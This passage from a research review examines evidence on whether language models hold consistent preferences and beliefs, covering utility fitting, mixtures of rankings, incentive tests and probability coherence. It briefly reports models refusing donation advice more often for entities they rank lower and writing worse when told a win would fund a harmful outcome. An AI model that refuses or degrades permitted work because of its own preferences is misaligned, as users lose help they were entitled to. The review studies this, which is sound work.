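In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument that models have preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which it would prefer. They sampled answers with the options in both orders, then fitted utilities with a Thurstonian model. This model resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise, whose size can differ between outcomes.

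In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if every choice were random. Fitted utilities also predicted choices better in larger models. In these models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity.

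The utilities also partly matched the models' free-text answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Developers would probably not have chosen some of the preferences. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

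The strongest form of the argument is that we would not expect a model repeating scattered opinions from its training data to be this consistent across hundreds of unrelated outcomes. Other studies find similar consistency. Bradley-Terry scales matched the direction of 99 per cent of Jaipersaud and Creager's comparisons between goals and 98 per cent of those between harms. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that one model's utilities for tasks correlated at 0.94 with those from three repeat runs. Repeat runs show that a measurement is reliable, but they don't test whether the preferences stay the same when the question changes.

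### When one ranking does not fit

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test than counting cycles. Under this test, if A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, A should beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. If A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, the model fails the test without creating a cycle, so a model can have few cycles and still not fit one ranking.

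In one study, seven open models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. Even with the wording and order held fixed, the choices for every combination of model and task departed from a single noisy ranking by more than chance would explain. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

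Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it picks one of three at random each time: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Then it ranks A above B two times in three, B above C two times in three, and C above A two times in three. Each of these comparisons has a logit difference of 0.69, and together they form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

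A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 when comparing city populations, which competing values can hardly explain. Some of the extra rankings may therefore reflect shortcuts or patchy knowledge.

Consistency also depends on what researchers ask for. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. A person who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should accept the second item plus $20 in place of the first. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

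### Preferences without incentives

People usually work harder for outcomes they care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do too. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

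The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the promises. Other comparisons tested whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the writing.

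| Version | Compared with | Share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with an interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays helped. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. A plea for effort did improve their work, so the models were able to write better.

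This is strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motives. It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences, because a person can sincerely prefer one charity to another and still translate a text equally well for either. The harmful outcomes also made the writing worse, although the models were not instructed to write worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect might be a by-product of refusal training. It could also be described as a preference that does affect performance.

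Preferences seem to have more influence on advice. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities that a user might donate to. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice in separate conversations about where to donate. This is unsurprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. It is more informative that all five models refused to give advice more often when the choice involved entities they ranked lower, although nobody had asked them to act on their preferences.

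Preferences had little or no effect on performance. On a reading test where right answers would supposedly earn donations for different entities, two models scored higher for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. A third tended to score lower for entities it preferred, and two showed no clear effect. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks with tools, though they had too little data to detect a small one.

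Preferences from survey-like questions can also mispredict actual choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such preferences to predict what models would do in the final round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions and the actual choices differed most consistently in how much money the models themselves ended up with.

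### One choice, two unknowns

A choice can reflect both what a model believes and what it values. Suppose a model has to say whether a patient is ill, and p is its probability that the patient is. To keep the expected cost low, it should answer "ill" if:

p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a model labels a patient "ill" or "healthy", and p is the probability it assigns to the patient being ill. If a missed illness and a false alarm are equally bad, the model should favour "ill" only when p is above 0.5. If a missed illness is ten times as bad, a p of 0.2 is enough, because 0.2 × 10 is greater than the 0.8 probability that the patient is healthy. A logit difference in favour of "ill" therefore doesn't reveal whether the model believes illness is more likely or prefers to avoid missing one.

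In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated preference from belief by asking models for a probability and a diagnosis in separate prompts. They then estimated which preferences among outcomes would best explain the diagnoses. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with a fixed set of preferences. All the models had trouble describing the preferences that their decisions implied.

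Moral verdicts have the same ambiguity. A model may lean toward "No, the act was not justified" because it believes a less harmful option was available, or because it gives more weight to the harm. A researcher could ask the model about the facts separately, as Yamin and colleagues did with the illness.

### What models say when asked

A model's answer to a question about language can differ from what its probabilities imply. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, measured this gap in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The direct method compares the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The prompted method asks the model which of the two words is more likely to come next, and compares their probabilities after that question. A model that could report its own predictions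 perfectly would give the same result with both methods.

The direct method nearly always did at least as well at identifying plausible words and grammatical sentences. The two measures correlated more weakly the less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. On this view, a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammar. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that extra time or resources would not help a model correct an error the way they help a person.

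The models in this study are old, but *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) revisited the question and concluded that models fail to introspect about their linguistic knowledge.

Both of Hu and Levy's methods use token probabilities, so two logit differences from one model can give conflicting results for the same sentence. A "Yes" minus "No" difference on a moral question is closer to the prompted method, since the model has to judge a described act rather than continue a text. This difference may therefore miss distinctions that the model represents, as it did with the base model in *Decoded but Unused*.

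### Degrees of belief or predictions of text?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that when researchers attribute credences to a model, they generally mean it literally, so their claims can be true or false. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, they warn, the usual methods may not measure them reliably, and the published attributions could be generally false.

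The best argument for reading token probabilities as credences is that a model can't predict text about the world very well without keeping track of facts about the world. Base models' probabilities for answers to factual questions are also fairly well calibrated, as one would expect of reasonable degrees of belief.

A token probability can instead be read as only a prediction about text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's probabilities as an approximation to the distribution of its training texts. On this reading, if a liar in a story is asked a question, a high probability for "Yes" means that the liar would probably say "Yes", whether or not it is true. This reading can also explain calibration, because printed answers to quiz questions are usually right, so a model that predicts them well will appear to have well-calibrated beliefs.

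*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) distinguishes the probability of a token from the probability of an event. Suppose someone asks whether a fair die will land on six. A model with accurate information about the die might answer "No" 99 per cent of the time, because "No" is the better one-word answer. Its logit difference for "Yes" against "No" would be −4.6, while a credence of one in six corresponds to −1.6.

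Interpreting a logit difference as a prediction about text fits base models best. Later training rewards certain responses, so a tuned model's probabilities no longer approximate the distribution of its original training texts. They could still be predictions of what a helpful assistant would say. But if the assistant's answers are accurate, coherent and connected to what the model does, it is less clear what saying that the model has beliefs would add.

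*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling something inside a model belief-like. Roughly, it should usually be right (accuracy), fit with related representations (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). One logit difference can't establish any of these, so testing for belief requires many related measurements.

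### Are the probabilities coherent?

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a two-answer probability of 0.7 when asked whether it will rain, and 0.6 when asked whether it will stay dry. Someone who paid $0.70 for a bet on rain and $0.60 for a bet on dry weather, each returning $1 if it wins, would spend $1.30 and be certain to get back only $1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to turn this idea into a test that needs no answer key. In logits, negating the question should reverse the sign of the difference and keep its size.

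*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities missed the negation rule by 0.293, while the probabilities it expressed in words missed it by 0.122. Jev, a model that returns probabilities with its decisions, missed it by 0.064. But Jev's probabilities for three options that covered every possibility still added up to about 1.14 rather than 1.

Response bias, which Huang measured in the same way with "approve" and "oppose", may explain part of such an error. A model could have a coherent belief and still fail the negation test because it favours the word "No". The uncorrected logit difference would then be a poor measure of that belief.

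Probabilities estimated from a model's internal activity may come closer to coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated them with probes and found that they were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. It cautions that they estimate how strongly the model's activity supports a statement, and are not direct readings of a hidden credence.

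Beliefs should also respond to evidence by the right amount. Bayes' rule takes a simple form in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log( P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false) )

Suppose a witness's report is four times as likely if a driver was drunk as if the driver was sober. The report should then add log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds of "drunk", whatever they were before. A second, independent report of the same strength should add another 1.39. Retelling the first report in more emotional words should add nothing. If a moral verdict is a belief in this sense, the tuned Gemma model's average framing shift of 12.18 would require evidence about 195,000 times as likely if the act was justified as if it was not. The sympathetic stories contained some extra facts, but hardly enough to support a shift that large.

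*Revealed Rationality* recommends testing coherence within a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles. For example, a model might answer as one speaker when the narrator is sympathetic and as another when the narrator is condemning. The difference between their answers would not make either speaker incoherent, but it would be hard to tell which logit difference, if either, expressed the model's own belief.
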